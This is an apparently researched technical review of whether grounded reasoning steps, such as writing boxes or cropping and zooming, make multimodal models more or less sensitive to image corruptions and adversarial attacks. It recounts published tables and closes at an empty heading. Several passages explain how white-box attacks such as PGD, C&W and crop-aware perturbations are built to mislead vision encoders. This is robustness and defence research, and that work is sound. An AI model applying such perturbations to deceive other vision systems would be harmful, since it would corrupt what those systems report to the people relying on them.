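# Visual grounding of reasoning steps and sensitivity to image noise in multimodal models

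## What grounded reasoning steps are, and what sensitivity to noise means

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Many of these models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question about a picture. Some produce grounded steps, which are tied to a particular place in the picture. In a grounded step, the model writes the coordinates of a box, or a program cuts out the region inside the box and gives it back to the model as a new picture. Grounded steps help models read small details in clean images, sometimes a lot. But many real images are grainy, blurred or badly lit, and it isn't obvious whether grounded steps help with those, since the extra step could introduce an error or help the model read the detail.

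### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a model is given a 2,048 by 2,048 pixel photograph of a till receipt and asked what the coffee cost. The receipt shows the price as 3.80, in digits 24 pixels tall.

Software often resizes the photograph before any network processes it. OpenAI's published rules for GPT-6 Astra limit an image to 2,500 patches of 32 by 32 pixels at the "high" detail setting. The receipt photograph would need 4,096, so the software shrinks it to 1,600 pixels on each side. The digits are then about 19 pixels tall, well under the height of one patch. The "original" setting would leave this photograph at full size. Anthropic's *Vision*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, gives patches of 28 by 28 pixels and different limits, which the photograph would also exceed.

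The vision encoder is the network that turns image pixels into the feature vectors a language model reads. *ResVision* (2026) describes how the encoder of Qwen3.8, an openly available model, processes an image. The encoder first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers. Attention layers then update each patch's numbers using those of the other patches. Finally, a small network merges each two-by-two group of patches into a single vector, called a visual token, which represents 32 by 32 pixels. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the words of the question and produces its answer piece by piece.

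The language model has access to the image only through these tokens. If 3.80 and 8.80 produce nearly the same tokens, reasoning cannot recover the difference from the digits themselves. The model may still get the price right, either because the total at the bottom of the receipt rules out 8.80 or because coffee seldom costs that much. The second inference needs no image. Blind accuracy measures how often a model answers correctly from the question and prior knowledge alone, when the image is missing or blank.

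The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same chain of encoder, merging network and language model, but not every model has it. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note that most models use a pretrained encoder, while Kimi K3's is trained from scratch alongside the language model. They add that a few recent models have no encoder, so the language model's own layers do the encoding.

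The size of a detail when it reaches the encoder matters a good deal. *ResVision* gives the example of a shoe with four white stripes. At the photograph's original size, the stripes spanned two visual tokens and the model counted three stripes. When the whole photograph was enlarged four times, they spanned eight tokens and the model counted four. Enlarging the photograph spread the same stripes over more tokens without adding any information. A crop can do the same for one small region.

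### Four ways to answer

In direct answering, the model answers from the image and question without writing intermediate steps. Its whole output might be "3.80". Image noise can affect the answer only through the one set of visual tokens.

A textual chain of thought is intermediate reasoning written only in words, without image coordinates or crops. For example, a model reading a receipt might write that it lists three items, that coffee is the second, and that the number beside it is 3.80. Each sentence becomes input to the next, so a misreading stays in the text once written, while the visual tokens do not change.

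The model can also write coordinates into its text, for instance that the price is in the box [1040, 700, 1100, 720], where the numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels. This is a grounded step, but the model receives no new pixels, since the encoder has still run only once. The box gives a specific location that later steps can build on and a person can check. Choosing the image region that holds the evidence is called localisation. It is usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area they cover together, with 1 for a perfect match. IoU can give a higher score to a box that cuts off part of the evidence than to one that contains all of it. The true box here is 60 pixels wide and 20 tall. A predicted box of the same size, shifted sideways by half its width, cuts the price in two and scores 0.33. A box twice as wide and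 twice as tall, with the whole price inside it, scores 0.25.

The fourth way is to feed a crop back to the model. *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025) describes this loop for Anthropic's models. The model specifies a region by its pixel coordinates. A short program crops that region from the full-resolution original, enlarges it as far as the size limit allows and returns it. The model then answers or specifies another region. In *VisReason* (2025), each step pairs a written rationale with a box, and the crop of that box feeds the next step.

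Researchers use the term "thinking with images" for reasoning in which the model calls image operations, mostly crop and zoom, and reads the result before continuing. *IQA-T1* (2026) places such tool calls at the lowest of three levels, below writing image-editing code and generating new images as reasoning steps.

A model that crops an image still has the original view. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three routes to the answer once a model can crop: directly from the whole image and the question, through the content of the crop, and through the act of requesting a crop, which can strengthen a guess regardless of what the crop shows. Noise in the photograph affects both the whole image and the crop, because the crop comes from the same damaged pixels, and it can also shift the box that the model selects. Cropping creates difficulties even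 on clean images. The encoder processes the crop separately and numbers positions from the crop's corner, so the model has to infer where the enlarged detail belongs in the original. A tight crop also removes context, so a crop of "3.80" no longer shows the word "coffee".

In this literature, "direct" answering can still include reasoning text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, write an attempt at a question as the sequence z₁, v₁, …, z_K, v_K, z_{K+1}, ŷ, where each z is a stretch of reasoning text, each v is a crop and ŷ is the answer. They call the case K = 0, where only z₁ and ŷ remain, direct answering. This is strictly direct only if z₁ is empty. Otherwise, comparing it with K > 0 means comparing a textual chain of thought with reasoning that uses crops.

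### Where the crop method came from

Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Visual CoT*, supplied the training data that made the method common. The dataset has 438,000 questions, each with an answer and a box around the region that holds the evidence. About 4,000 of the questions concern scanned receipts. The boxes cover 13.2% of the image area on average, so most of what a model processes is irrelevant to the question. When given an added instruction, their model, VisCoT, first outputs the box. The same encoder then processes the crop, and the model answers using features from both the full image and the crop. Without the instruction, VisCoT answers directly, so the two methods can be compared within one model. Its training is relevant to noise because the crops always came from the correct boxes, never from the model's own predictions, so VisCoT had no bad crops to learn to recover from.

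OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (April 2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which crop, zoom and rotate images within their chain of thought without a separate vision model. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V*, a visual search benchmark. It also listed perception errors as a limitation, since misreading an image can lead to a wrong answer even when the tool calls are correct. Both models are now deprecated.

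By 2026 cropping had become common. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a Google model that writes Python code to crop and annotate images, with a gain of 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. In July 2026 measurements reported in Yasser and Abrams's guide, Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 29% of 100 questions about dense charts without the zoom tool and 73% with it, while the average cost per question rose from $0.08 to $0.95. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* explains that developers can omit the tool when a single pass is enough.

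*ResVision* tests cropping on four models with open weights, including Kimi-K3. In its tests, enlarging the whole image without cropping narrows the gap between a single pass and repeated crop-and-zoom. Some of the apparent benefit of grounding therefore comes from magnification, and a comparison under noise that doesn't hold magnification fixed will mix the two effects.

### Two kinds of noise

A corruption is image damage of a stated severity that isn't aimed at the model, such as sensor noise, blur or low contrast. Examples include a receipt photo taken in a dim café and one that a phone has compressed too heavily. According to Anthropic's guide, heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read. An adversarial perturbation is a small image change that someone computes to make a particular model fail.

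Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested both image corruptions and adversarial attacks, and found that the crop method on average loses a larger share of its accuracy than direct answering does. The corruptions follow the five severity levels of ImageNet-C, a standard set of image distortions. Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, has a standard deviation of 0.08 at the mildest level and 0.38 at the harshest, where 1 is the full range of brightness. The attacks are "white-box", meaning that they use the model's own weights, and they search for the pixel changes that push the encoder's output furthest from its clean value. In three of the four attacks, no pixel moves by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, about 0.03, even at the harshest level. That is less than half the standard deviation of the mildest Gaussian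 noise. A model can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under an attack that a person would hardly notice, so we can infer little about one kind from results on the other.

### Measuring the damage

Accuracy under noise is the share of questions a model gets right on the damaged images. The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under noise, in percentage points. The relative drop, which some papers call the performance drop rate, divides that loss by where the model started:

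relative drop = (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy) / clean accuracy

The measures can disagree about which model is better off. In this invented example, one model answers directly and the other uses crops.

| | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 10% |
| Crop fed back | 80% | 64% | 16 points | 20% |

A model can be more sensitive to noise than another and still perform better on noisy images. The crop model has twice the relative drop, but it is still the better choice for noisy receipts.

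Accounting for blind accuracy can reverse the comparison again. Suppose the questions are multiple-choice and both models get 40% right with a blank image. The image then adds only 10 points to direct answering's accuracy, and noise removes 5 of them, or half. The image adds 40 points to the crop model's accuracy, and noise removes 16, or two fifths. By this measure, the crop model is more robust. The relative drop is also unstable when clean accuracy is low. If a model gets 10 of 100 clean questions right, one more or one fewer correct answer under noise changes its relative drop by ten percentage points.

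A drop in accuracy is not always a fault, either. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats lower accuracy under Gaussian blur as a good sign, because a model that relies on fine visual detail should do worse when blur removes it. A model that ignored the image would have a relative drop of zero.

### Mechanism and protection

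Grounded steps and noise raise two separate questions. The first is about mechanism: how damaged pixels lead to a wrong answer, and whether a grounded step adds a new way for that to happen. The second is about protection: whether, at a given level of noise, a model gets more questions right with grounded steps than without them. A yes to one does not settle the other. In the table, the crop adds 30 points on clean images and 19 on noisy ones, so it still helps under noise, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures alone why the gain is 11 points smaller.

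There are six candidate explanations for what a grounded step does under noise. Several can be true at once, even for one model across different questions.

- The step inherits the encoder's weakness, because the same encoder processes the photograph and the crop, and damage that makes a 3 look like an 8 in one is likely to do so in the other.
- Noise leads the model to choose the wrong region, and it then reads the price of the sandwich perfectly well.
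- Written errors propagate, meaning that a mistake in one step changes the steps that follow it; *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found answers right 87.8% of the time when a model's written claims about the image were accurate and 26.9% when they were not, although a hard image could cause both failures.
- The model simply depends more on the image, and so has more to lose when the image gets worse.
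- The model does not use the region at all, as Wang and colleagues found in many attempts, in which case damage to the crop should hardly matter.
- A second look corrects the first, because magnification makes the digits legible or because good attempts outvote a bad one, which is the approach of *Reliable Thinking with Images* (2026), a method that samples several chains of reasoning, filters out the unreliable ones and takes a vote among the rest.

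## How noise in the image reaches a grounded step

When a model crops a damaged photograph, the crop goes through the same vision encoder as the photograph did. Grounded steps can therefore inherit the encoder's weaknesses, and those weaknesses may affect the result twice, once when the model encodes the photograph and again when it encodes the crop. How much this matters depends on the kind of damage and on when the software resizes the image.

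### One encoder, two readings

The model first receives features f(s(Y)), where Y is the damaged photograph, s is any shrinking that the software does, and f is the encoder. It uses these features and the question to pick a box b. A program then cuts b out of Y, and the model receives a second set of features, f(c(Y, b)), where c is the crop. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Context or Local Detail?*, write the loop in much the same way, with one encoder for every view. When the model answers directly, it uses only f(s(Y)), so the noise enters once instead of twice.

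The errors in the two readings are related. Suppose the encoder misreads the price of the coffee in 20% of noisy photographs from the overview, and in 20% from the crop. If the errors were independent, both readings would be wrong in only 4% of photographs. If they always coincided, both would be wrong in 20%, and the crop would be useless as a check. The actual rate is probably between 4% and 20%. The same grain is in both views, and the same weights process it, but the crop shows the digit at a different size and divides it into patches differently, so the encoder won't always make the same mistake. A second photograph would be a better check, since its grain would be different.

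In a supplementary experiment at the harshest severity, Xu and colleagues compared damaging only the whole image with damaging both the image and the crop. For the eight corruptions, damaging both gave lower accuracy in all 64 comparisons, by 5.3 percentage points on average. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state whether the crop in the "image only" condition came from the clean photograph. If it did, making the second reading noisy lowered accuracy by roughly 5.3 points. If it came from the damaged photograph, the experiment damaged an already noisy crop again, which is a less realistic test. The "image only" accuracies for corruptions are the same as those in the paper's main results, so the ambiguity affects those too.

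The results for adversarial attacks fit the double-reading argument much less well. Attacking the crop in addition to the image raised accuracy in 14 of 32 comparisons.

### What a crop can restore

A crop contains only what was already in the damaged photograph. The choice of box adds nothing either, since the model computes the box from that photograph and the question. If A is the true price and I(A; ·) is the amount of information that something carries about it, then

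I(A; s(Y), c(Y, b)) ≤ I(A; Y)

This is a case of the data processing inequality, the standard result in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. But the model started with only s(Y), so a crop from the full-resolution original can restore detail lost in the shrinking. A crop can also help when the image wasn't shrunk, because the encoder itself loses detail, as with the shoe stripes in the previous section. It can't recover detail that the camera never recorded.

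Jiang and colleagues estimate that enlarging a box to the full input size increases the effective resolution in each direction by a factor of about 1/√r, where r is the fraction of the image the box covers. For a box of the average size in VisCoT's training data, the factor is about 2.8.

In a constructed example, a photograph is 1,344 pixels on each side, and the encoder accepts images 224 pixels on each side. Each pixel carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, the second-mildest Gaussian level that Xu and colleagues use. The photograph also has a blur 3 pixels wide, and it shows a price in digits 24 pixels tall. Shrinking the photograph by a factor of six averages each block of 36 pixels into one, which divides the noise's standard deviation by 6, to 0.02. A 224-pixel crop at native resolution averages no pixels, so its noise stays at 0.12.

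| | Whole image, shrunk to 224 pixels | 224-pixel crop at native resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Height of a digit | 4 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Noise in each pixel | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Width of the blur | 0.5 pixels | 3 pixels |

The crop's digits are legible, but it has six times as much noise per pixel as the overview, where the digits are only 4 pixels tall and probably illegible. The crop also contains everything the overview shows of this region, since averaging its pixels in blocks of 36 would reproduce the overview. Experiments would have to show whether the encoder can do something equivalent to this averaging. If it can't, zooming in could make the answer worse when the overview already shows enough detail, as it might for a question about a bird's overall colour.

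Blur, by contrast, is an eighth of a digit's height in both views, so zooming doesn't make it worse relative to the text. The overview can show detail down to about 6 original pixels, and the crop down to about 3. A blur 12 pixels wide would already have destroyed all the detail that shrinking removes, so the crop would only magnify what was left.

So zooming should help most when the evidence is small and the damage is mild relative to it. It should do little against a blur wider than the digits' strokes, or against low contrast, which is the same in both views. Noise that neighbouring pixels share, as often happens after JPEG compression, is an intermediate case because averaging removes less of it. If every pair of pixels in a block had a correlation of 0.1, the noise in the overview would be 0.042 instead of 0.02, which would reduce the overview's advantage over the crop.

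All this assumes that the noise was in the photograph before the software shrank it. An experimenter might instead shrink the image first and then add noise of 0.12. A model answering directly would then see six times as much noise as in the example. A crop from the small noisy image could not restore the detail lost in shrinking, so any benefit would have to come from magnification. If the experimenter took the crop from the clean original and added fresh noise, the two views would have independent noise. The crop would then be almost as good as a second photograph, which a model with a single noisy image doesn't have.

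These designs could easily lead to different conclusions about grounded steps, and Xu and colleagues don't state which order they used. Their settings for elastic distortion, which warps the image, are multiples of 224 pixels. This suggests that they damaged small images, but they may have copied the settings from ImageNet-C.

With current models, cropping gives up less noise averaging and recovers less detail, because the full image is shrunk less. The OpenAI limit described in the previous section shrinks the receipt photograph only from 2,048 pixels to 1,600, which would reduce independent noise from 0.12 to about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues' results on clean images are consistent with this. With InternVL2-8B, an older open model, zooming in worked best for small objects. With the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, drawing the box on the full image often worked better than zooming, even for fairly small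 objects.

### Replacing the encoder

If the encoder causes the sensitivity, replacing it should change how noise affects the model. Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that connects a language model to CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, ran the cleanest version of this test. They fine-tuned CLIP so that the features of an attacked image stay close to the features that the original CLIP gives for the clean image. For each training image x, their method, FARE, minimises

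max ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

where f is the new encoder, f₀ is the original one, and the maximum is over all images z that differ from x by no more than a set amount at any pixel. Because the features of clean images also stay roughly where they were, the new encoder can replace the old one with no retraining of the language model. Any change in the results must then come from the encoder.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, used much larger encoders whose training included attacked images throughout, and retrained the language model to work with them. This made the models far more robust, but the best encoder had about a billion parameters compared with CLIP's 304 million, so size may explain some of the gain. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, removed this confound by using a robust encoder of the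 same size as CLIP.

The table gives accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Each arrow goes from the result with standard CLIP to the result with the robust encoder, and the limit is the most the attack may change any pixel. The studies used different attacks, so comparisons are safer within a row than between rows.

| Study | Language model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Limit |
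|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | unchanged | 37.1% → 27.6% | 0% → 10.9% | 4/255 |
| Malik and colleagues (2025) | retrained | 44.1% → 24.3% | 0% → 14.5% | 4/255 |
| Malik and colleagues (2026) | retrained | 42.9% → 39.0% | 0% → 16.4% | 8/255 |

A transfer test by Schlarmann and colleagues also shows that the encoder matters a great deal under attack. They computed attacks against OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model, and then gave the attacked images to LLaVA. LLaVA's score for describing the images fell to 25.5, compared with about 115 on clean images. With one of the FARE encoders instead, it scored 115.9 on the same attacked images.

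Training the rest of the model on attacked images didn't make up for an encoder that wasn't robust. In 2026, Malik and colleagues trained a standard CLIP-based LLaVA this way. Its average accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and its accuracy under their strongest attack stayed at zero. When the model started with a robust encoder, the same kind of training raised accuracy under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. This is decent evidence that later processing can't easily undo what an attack does to the features, at least in models of this kind.

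Adding a robust encoder alongside the weak one didn't work either, because an attacker who can compute gradients through the whole model needs only one weak encoder. In the 2025 study, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both standard CLIP and their best robust encoder. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 4/255, the combined model's captioning score was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone and 12.4 for CLIP alone.

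A robust encoder does not necessarily protect against ordinary grain and blur. The 2025 study also measured how much caption scores fell between the mildest and harshest severity of 15 image corruptions. The robust encoder's score fell more than standard CLIP's on 10 of them. Under low contrast it lost 96% of its score and CLIP lost 31%, and in fog it lost 57% and CLIP 14%. It did better than CLIP on Gaussian noise (28% against 34%) and JPEG compression (2% against 11%). The FARE encoder did worse than CLIP on 13 of the 15. The better resilience to corruptions claimed in the paper's introduction is mostly limited to comparisons with other robust encoders.

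These results still support the idea that much of the sensitivity arises in the encoder, because changing the encoder changed the losses a lot, though it often made them larger. Studies of encoders alone also support this idea. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models and found that the encoder's architecture strongly affects its sensitivity to blur. Bao and colleagues found that corruption makes CLIP's features bunch together, both within a category and between categories, which presumably makes them harder to tell apart, whether the model is choosing a region or reading a digit.

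Researchers can also intervene outside the encoder. In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved answers on degraded images while keeping the encoder frozen.

### From features to boxes

Answers to questions are only indirect evidence about grounded steps, because a grounded step also needs a box. *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that makes a small change to the image, chosen to move the encoder's features as far as possible from their clean values without using the model's output. This is enough to make the model predict the wrong box. Xu and colleagues use the same approach for their attacks. Damage to the features can therefore change which region the model chooses.

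A natural reverse test would be to fit a robust encoder and check whether the boxes stay in place under noise. The robust-encoder studies above report results for captions, question answering, invented objects and harmful outputs, but not for boxes. Schlarmann and colleagues list perception tasks among those they didn't examine.

If a robust encoder keeps the features of an attacked image close to those of the clean image, the box computed from them should stay close too. But a robust encoder can also lose fine detail on clean images, as the fall from 44.1% to 24.3% on TextVQA suggests, so its boxes might be steadier but less accurate. The size-matched encoder from 2026 loses much less accuracy on clean text, which makes it the better candidate for this test.

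### Does cropping weaken an attack?

An adversarial perturbation is tuned to a particular arrangement of pixels, and a crop changes that arrangement. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, tested how much this matters by shifting attacked images sideways and wrapping the pixels that left one edge around to the other. LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides images into patches 14 pixels wide. In one example, a shift of 3 pixels restored the correct answer, but a shift of 14 pixels did not. The longer shift moves the image by one patch, so the patches change position but keep the same contents. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, showed the same pattern, as shifts of one or two patch widths gave little protection and most other shifts gave much more.

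A crop will usually break this alignment. If the program doesn't resize the crop and its corner falls at random, the old patches have a 1 in 196 chance of lining up in both directions. Most programs also enlarge the crop, and Chen and colleagues found that rescaling weakens attacks. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image raised LLaVA's accuracy on attacked TextVQA images from 10.9% to 40.4%, against 48.6% on clean images. Random noise can also disrupt an attack. When Malik and colleagues added it to attacked images in their 2026 study, the similarity between CLIP's features for the attacked and clean versions rose from 0.53 to 0.71. An attack computed for the full image should therefore do less harm in the crop than in the overview.

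This doesn't guarantee a better answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*, built a defence on the observation that attacks are sensitive to cropping. One model answers from part of the image, and its answer prompts a model that has the whole image. They report that this cut the average success rate of attacks by 76.3%. But when Chen and colleagues tested the same defence, it raised LLaVA's accuracy on attacked TextVQA images only from 10.9% to 12.0%, and slightly reduced the accuracy of InternVL3.5-4B.

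The two evaluations use different attacks and different measures, which may explain much of the disagreement. It may also matter that the final model still processes the whole attacked image. Chen and colleagues' own method transforms that image first, so the model never receives the original attacked version. VisCoT is more like the defence that did badly, since it answers from the features of both the full image and the crop. A clean reading of the crop would have to outweigh a badly corrupted reading of the full image, which has already influenced where the crop is.

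An attacker can also plan for cropping. *MAA* (2025) computes its perturbations over enlarged crops from across the image, so they don't depend on a single view. Chen and colleagues found that attacks designed against their defence regained some effectiveness, though the defended model stayed more accurate than the undefended one.

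## The main experiment: accuracy on corrupted images with and without grounded steps

In September 2025, Xu and colleagues published the most direct test so far of how grounded steps behave under noise. They gave models the same damaged images twice, once asking for a direct answer and once having the model choose a box and read the crop. With crops, the models usually got more of the damaged images right, but their accuracy also fell by a larger proportion relative to clean images. The published tables support the first result well. The evidence for the second is weaker, and the larger drop could have causes other than noise building up from step to step.

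### Set-up and headline results

Xu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) and VisCoT-7B-224 (2024), which accepts only 224×224-pixel images. Both models have about seven billion parameters and are far weaker than the models people use today.

The questions came from four datasets: CUB (photographs of birds), SROIE (scanned receipts), DocVQA (document pages) and TextCaps (photographs containing text). GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Xu and colleagues ran both models with and without the crop step. They don't explain how they got LLaVA-1.5, which lacks VisCoT's training on crops, to choose its boxes.

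The experiment used twelve kinds of image noise. Eight were corruptions: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, defocus blur, zoom blur, pixelation, elastic distortion and low contrast. The other four were attacks, which search for harmful pixel changes in different ways. FGSM takes a single step, BIM and PGD take up to 500 small ones, and C&W penalises the overall size of the change instead of capping it at each pixel. Two models, four datasets and twelve kinds of noise give 96 settings for comparing direct answering to answering with crops.

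Xu and colleagues report a mean relative drop in accuracy of 26.3% with crops and 18.6% without. By their count, the drop was larger with crops in 70 of the 96 settings. Yet accuracy on the noisy images was higher with crops in 79 settings. Their plot of LLaVA's accuracy on the bird photographs across severities shows a steeper fall with crops, but accuracy mostly stays above that of direct answering.

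The headline averages probably cover only the harshest of the five severities. Xu and colleagues don't state the severity in the main tables, but the accuracies for all eight corruptions exactly match those in an appendix table for severity 5. At this severity, the low-contrast images keep 5% of their original contrast, and the defocus blur has a radius of 10 pixels. We can therefore learn little from the averages about accuracy on a slightly grainy photograph.

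### Recounting the tables

The summary figures don't quite match the tables. Xu and colleagues report a larger drop with crops in 70 settings, but the tables show 64. They also report a larger drop with crops in 100% of the TextCaps settings, but the table shows 22 of 24. The exceptions are LLaVA under zoom blur and under low contrast. For direct answering, they report an average drop of 18.6%, but the listed drops average 20.1%.

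Some of the listed drops are also wrong. The table of relative drops gives 90.9% for LLaVA with crops on receipts under zoom blur, but the accuracy table shows a fall from 33.0% to 30.0%, which is a drop of 9.1%. A noisy accuracy of 3.0% would give 90.9%, so one of the tables probably has a misplaced decimal point. The accuracy table is more likely to be right, because the appendix also gives 30.0%, and 25.8% after further damage to the crop. Three other entries in the table of drops have the wrong sign, listing LLaVA's gains in direct accuracy on the bird photographs under BIM, FGSM and C&W as losses.

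Recalculating all the drops from the accuracies gives means of 25.5% with crops and 19.4% without. The count stays at 64 because one correction favours each side. The appendix and the main table still disagree about attacks on VisCoT's bird questions, where the appendix accuracies are 10 to 28 points lower. Using the appendix figures would add about one point to the mean drop with crops.

The size of the gap also depends on how one averages.

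| Method of averaging | Direct answering | With crops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 18.6% | 26.3% | 7.7 points |
| Recalculated from the accuracies | 19.4% | 25.5% | 6.1 points |
| Recalculated, counting any rise under noise as no change | 22.8% | 26.1% | 3.3 points |
| Total accuracy lost divided by total clean accuracy | 10.8% | 22.9% | 12.1 points |

The last method reduces the influence of settings with very low clean accuracy, where relative drops are unstable. Models with crops lose more accuracy under all four methods, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the typing errors. But the gap can be anywhere from 3 to 12 points, so it is a poor basis for a precise claim.

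The results also differ greatly across the four datasets. Each figure in the next table is an average over both models and, for noisy images, over all twelve kinds of noise. The first number in each pair is for direct answering and the second is for crops.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Mean relative drop | Larger drop with crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 58.0%, 76.0% | 61.0%, 69.0% | −5.2%, 9.2% | 20 of 24 settings |
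| SROIE (receipts) | 9.5%, 33.9% | 6.0%, 21.6% | 36.2%, 36.4% | 10 of 24 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 14.3%, 23.8% | 10.4%, 17.6% | 27.0%, 25.5% | 12 of 24 |
| TextCaps (text in photographs) | 54.0%, 64.8% | 43.7%, 44.9% | 19.3%, 30.9% | 22 of 24 |

On receipts and documents, the two methods lose about the same share of their accuracy. The whole gap comes from the bird photographs and TextCaps. This doesn't fit well with the idea that every extra visual step adds to the loss, since reading a receipt depends on fine detail at least as much as judging the colour of a bird does.

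The result in favour of crops is more reliable. The count of 79 settings where crops helped is correct, and three of the other 17 were ties. Across all 96 settings, crops raised accuracy from 33.9% to 49.6% on clean images and from 30.3% to 38.3% on images with the harshest noise, so the noise removed about half of the benefit. On TextCaps, it removed nearly all of the benefit.

### Low baselines and small samples

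Even with clean images, direct answering was right on only 9 to 10% of the receipt questions and 11.5 to 17% of the document questions. The low input resolution is a likely reason. LLaVA's direct accuracy on receipts rose from 9% to 17% under elastic distortion, which, with such a low baseline, counted as a relative drop of −88.9%.

Direct answering was surprisingly often more accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones. This happened in 26 of the 96 settings, compared with 7 when the models used crops. Some of these gains are hard to believe. Under the harshest zoom blur, VisCoT's direct accuracy on TextCaps rose from 56% to 65%, while LLaVA's fell from 52% to 14.6%, even though the two models have closely related designs. With crops, LLaVA also scored higher on documents under the harshest Gaussian noise (26.4%) than on clean pages (21.0%).

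Small samples could explain some of this. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of questions, but all 52 accuracies for the bird photographs in their main table are even whole numbers, as they would be if there were 50 questions. In that case, each answer was worth two percentage points, and differences of several points could easily be chance.

Averaging over many kinds of noise doesn't remove this problem, because every relative drop is calculated from the same clean accuracy. Suppose direct answering scored 58% on the clean bird photographs by bad luck and should have scored 64%, a difference of three questions in 50. Its mean drop would change from −5.2% to 4.7%, and most of the gap between the two methods on this dataset would disappear. The two models aren't a fully independent check either, since with crops their accuracies on the bird photographs are identical for clean images and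 for six of the twelve kinds of noise.

### Did the models with crops have more to lose?

The relative drop corrects for one method starting from a higher accuracy, but not for guessing. Xu and colleagues didn't measure blind accuracy on the bird questions, but suppose it is 50%, as it might be if they all had yes-or-no answers. Suppose also that noise destroys half of each method's gain from having the image.

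| | Direct answering | With crops |
|---|---|---|
| Blind accuracy (assumed) | 50% | 50% |
| Clean accuracy | 58% | 76% |
| Gain from the image | 8 points | 26 points |
| Gain left under noise | 4 points | 13 points |
| Noisy accuracy | 54% | 63% |
| Relative drop | 6.9% | 17.1% |

The relative drop is two and a half times as large with crops, although the noise did the same proportional damage to both methods. The crop step amplified nothing. It made the model better at using the image, and this left the model with more to lose. In general, if C is clean accuracy, B is blind accuracy and h is the share of the image's contribution that noise destroys, then

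relative drop = h × (C − B) / C = h × (1 − B/C)

For a given B above zero, the drop rises with C. A method that gains more from clean images will therefore look more fragile, even when h is the same. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), a study of medical images, uses the term "pseudo-robustness" for the opposite case, in which direct answering keeps a fairly high score because it relies on the question text. A training experiment in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests the same pattern. For all three base models, the method that trained attention directly also produced the model that depended most on fine detail, judged by how much it lost under blur.

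Xu and colleagues' results can test one prediction of the formula. If B is close to zero, the relative drop is about h, whatever the clean accuracy. A model can rarely guess the total on a receipt or a date in a document, so B should be low for these datasets. If crops add no sensitivity of their own, the drops with and without them should then be about equal. The drops for receipts are 36.4% with crops and 36.2% without, and those for documents are 25.5% with crops and 27.0% without, which fits the prediction.

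The results for the bird photographs fit the formula less well. It predicts that direct accuracy will fall, but accuracy rose from 58% to 61%. A clean score that was low by chance would explain the rise, but so would several other things.

TextCaps is the hardest case for this reading. Noise would have destroyed the same share of the image's contribution with and without crops only if blind accuracy were about 42%. That seems far too high for questions about text in photographs, and LLaVA's direct accuracy fell to 14.6% under zoom blur. This argument isn't conclusive, because a blurred word can mislead a model that would have guessed sensibly from a blank image. Still, TextCaps is the best evidence in the study that models with crops lose more for some reason other than guessing.

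Even there, cropping may not have spoiled any answers that the model would otherwise have got right. Crops let a model answer harder questions, and those may be the first to fail under noise. In a constructed example, a test has 50 questions about large print and 30 about small print. Direct answering gets only the 50 large-print questions right, while the crop method gets all 80 right. Noise then makes a tenth of the large print and half of the small print illegible to both methods. Direct answering falls from 50 correct answers to 45, a relative drop of 10%, and the crop method falls from 80 to 60, a relative drop of 25%. Both methods lose the same five large-print questions, and the crop method's other 15 losses are small-print questions that direct answering never got right.

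The TextCaps averages are compatible with this. Crops raised the models' accuracy by 10.8 percentage points on clean images and 1.2 points on noisy ones, so on average noise removed most of the benefit without making the crops harmful. VisCoT is a partial exception, since it scored 2 to 7 points lower on TextCaps with crops than without them under five of the eight corruptions. If those differences are real, some of the crops did turn right answers into wrong ones. Xu and colleagues report only totals, so readers can't compare the two methods on the questions that both got right with clean images.

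### Boxes, attention and extra regions

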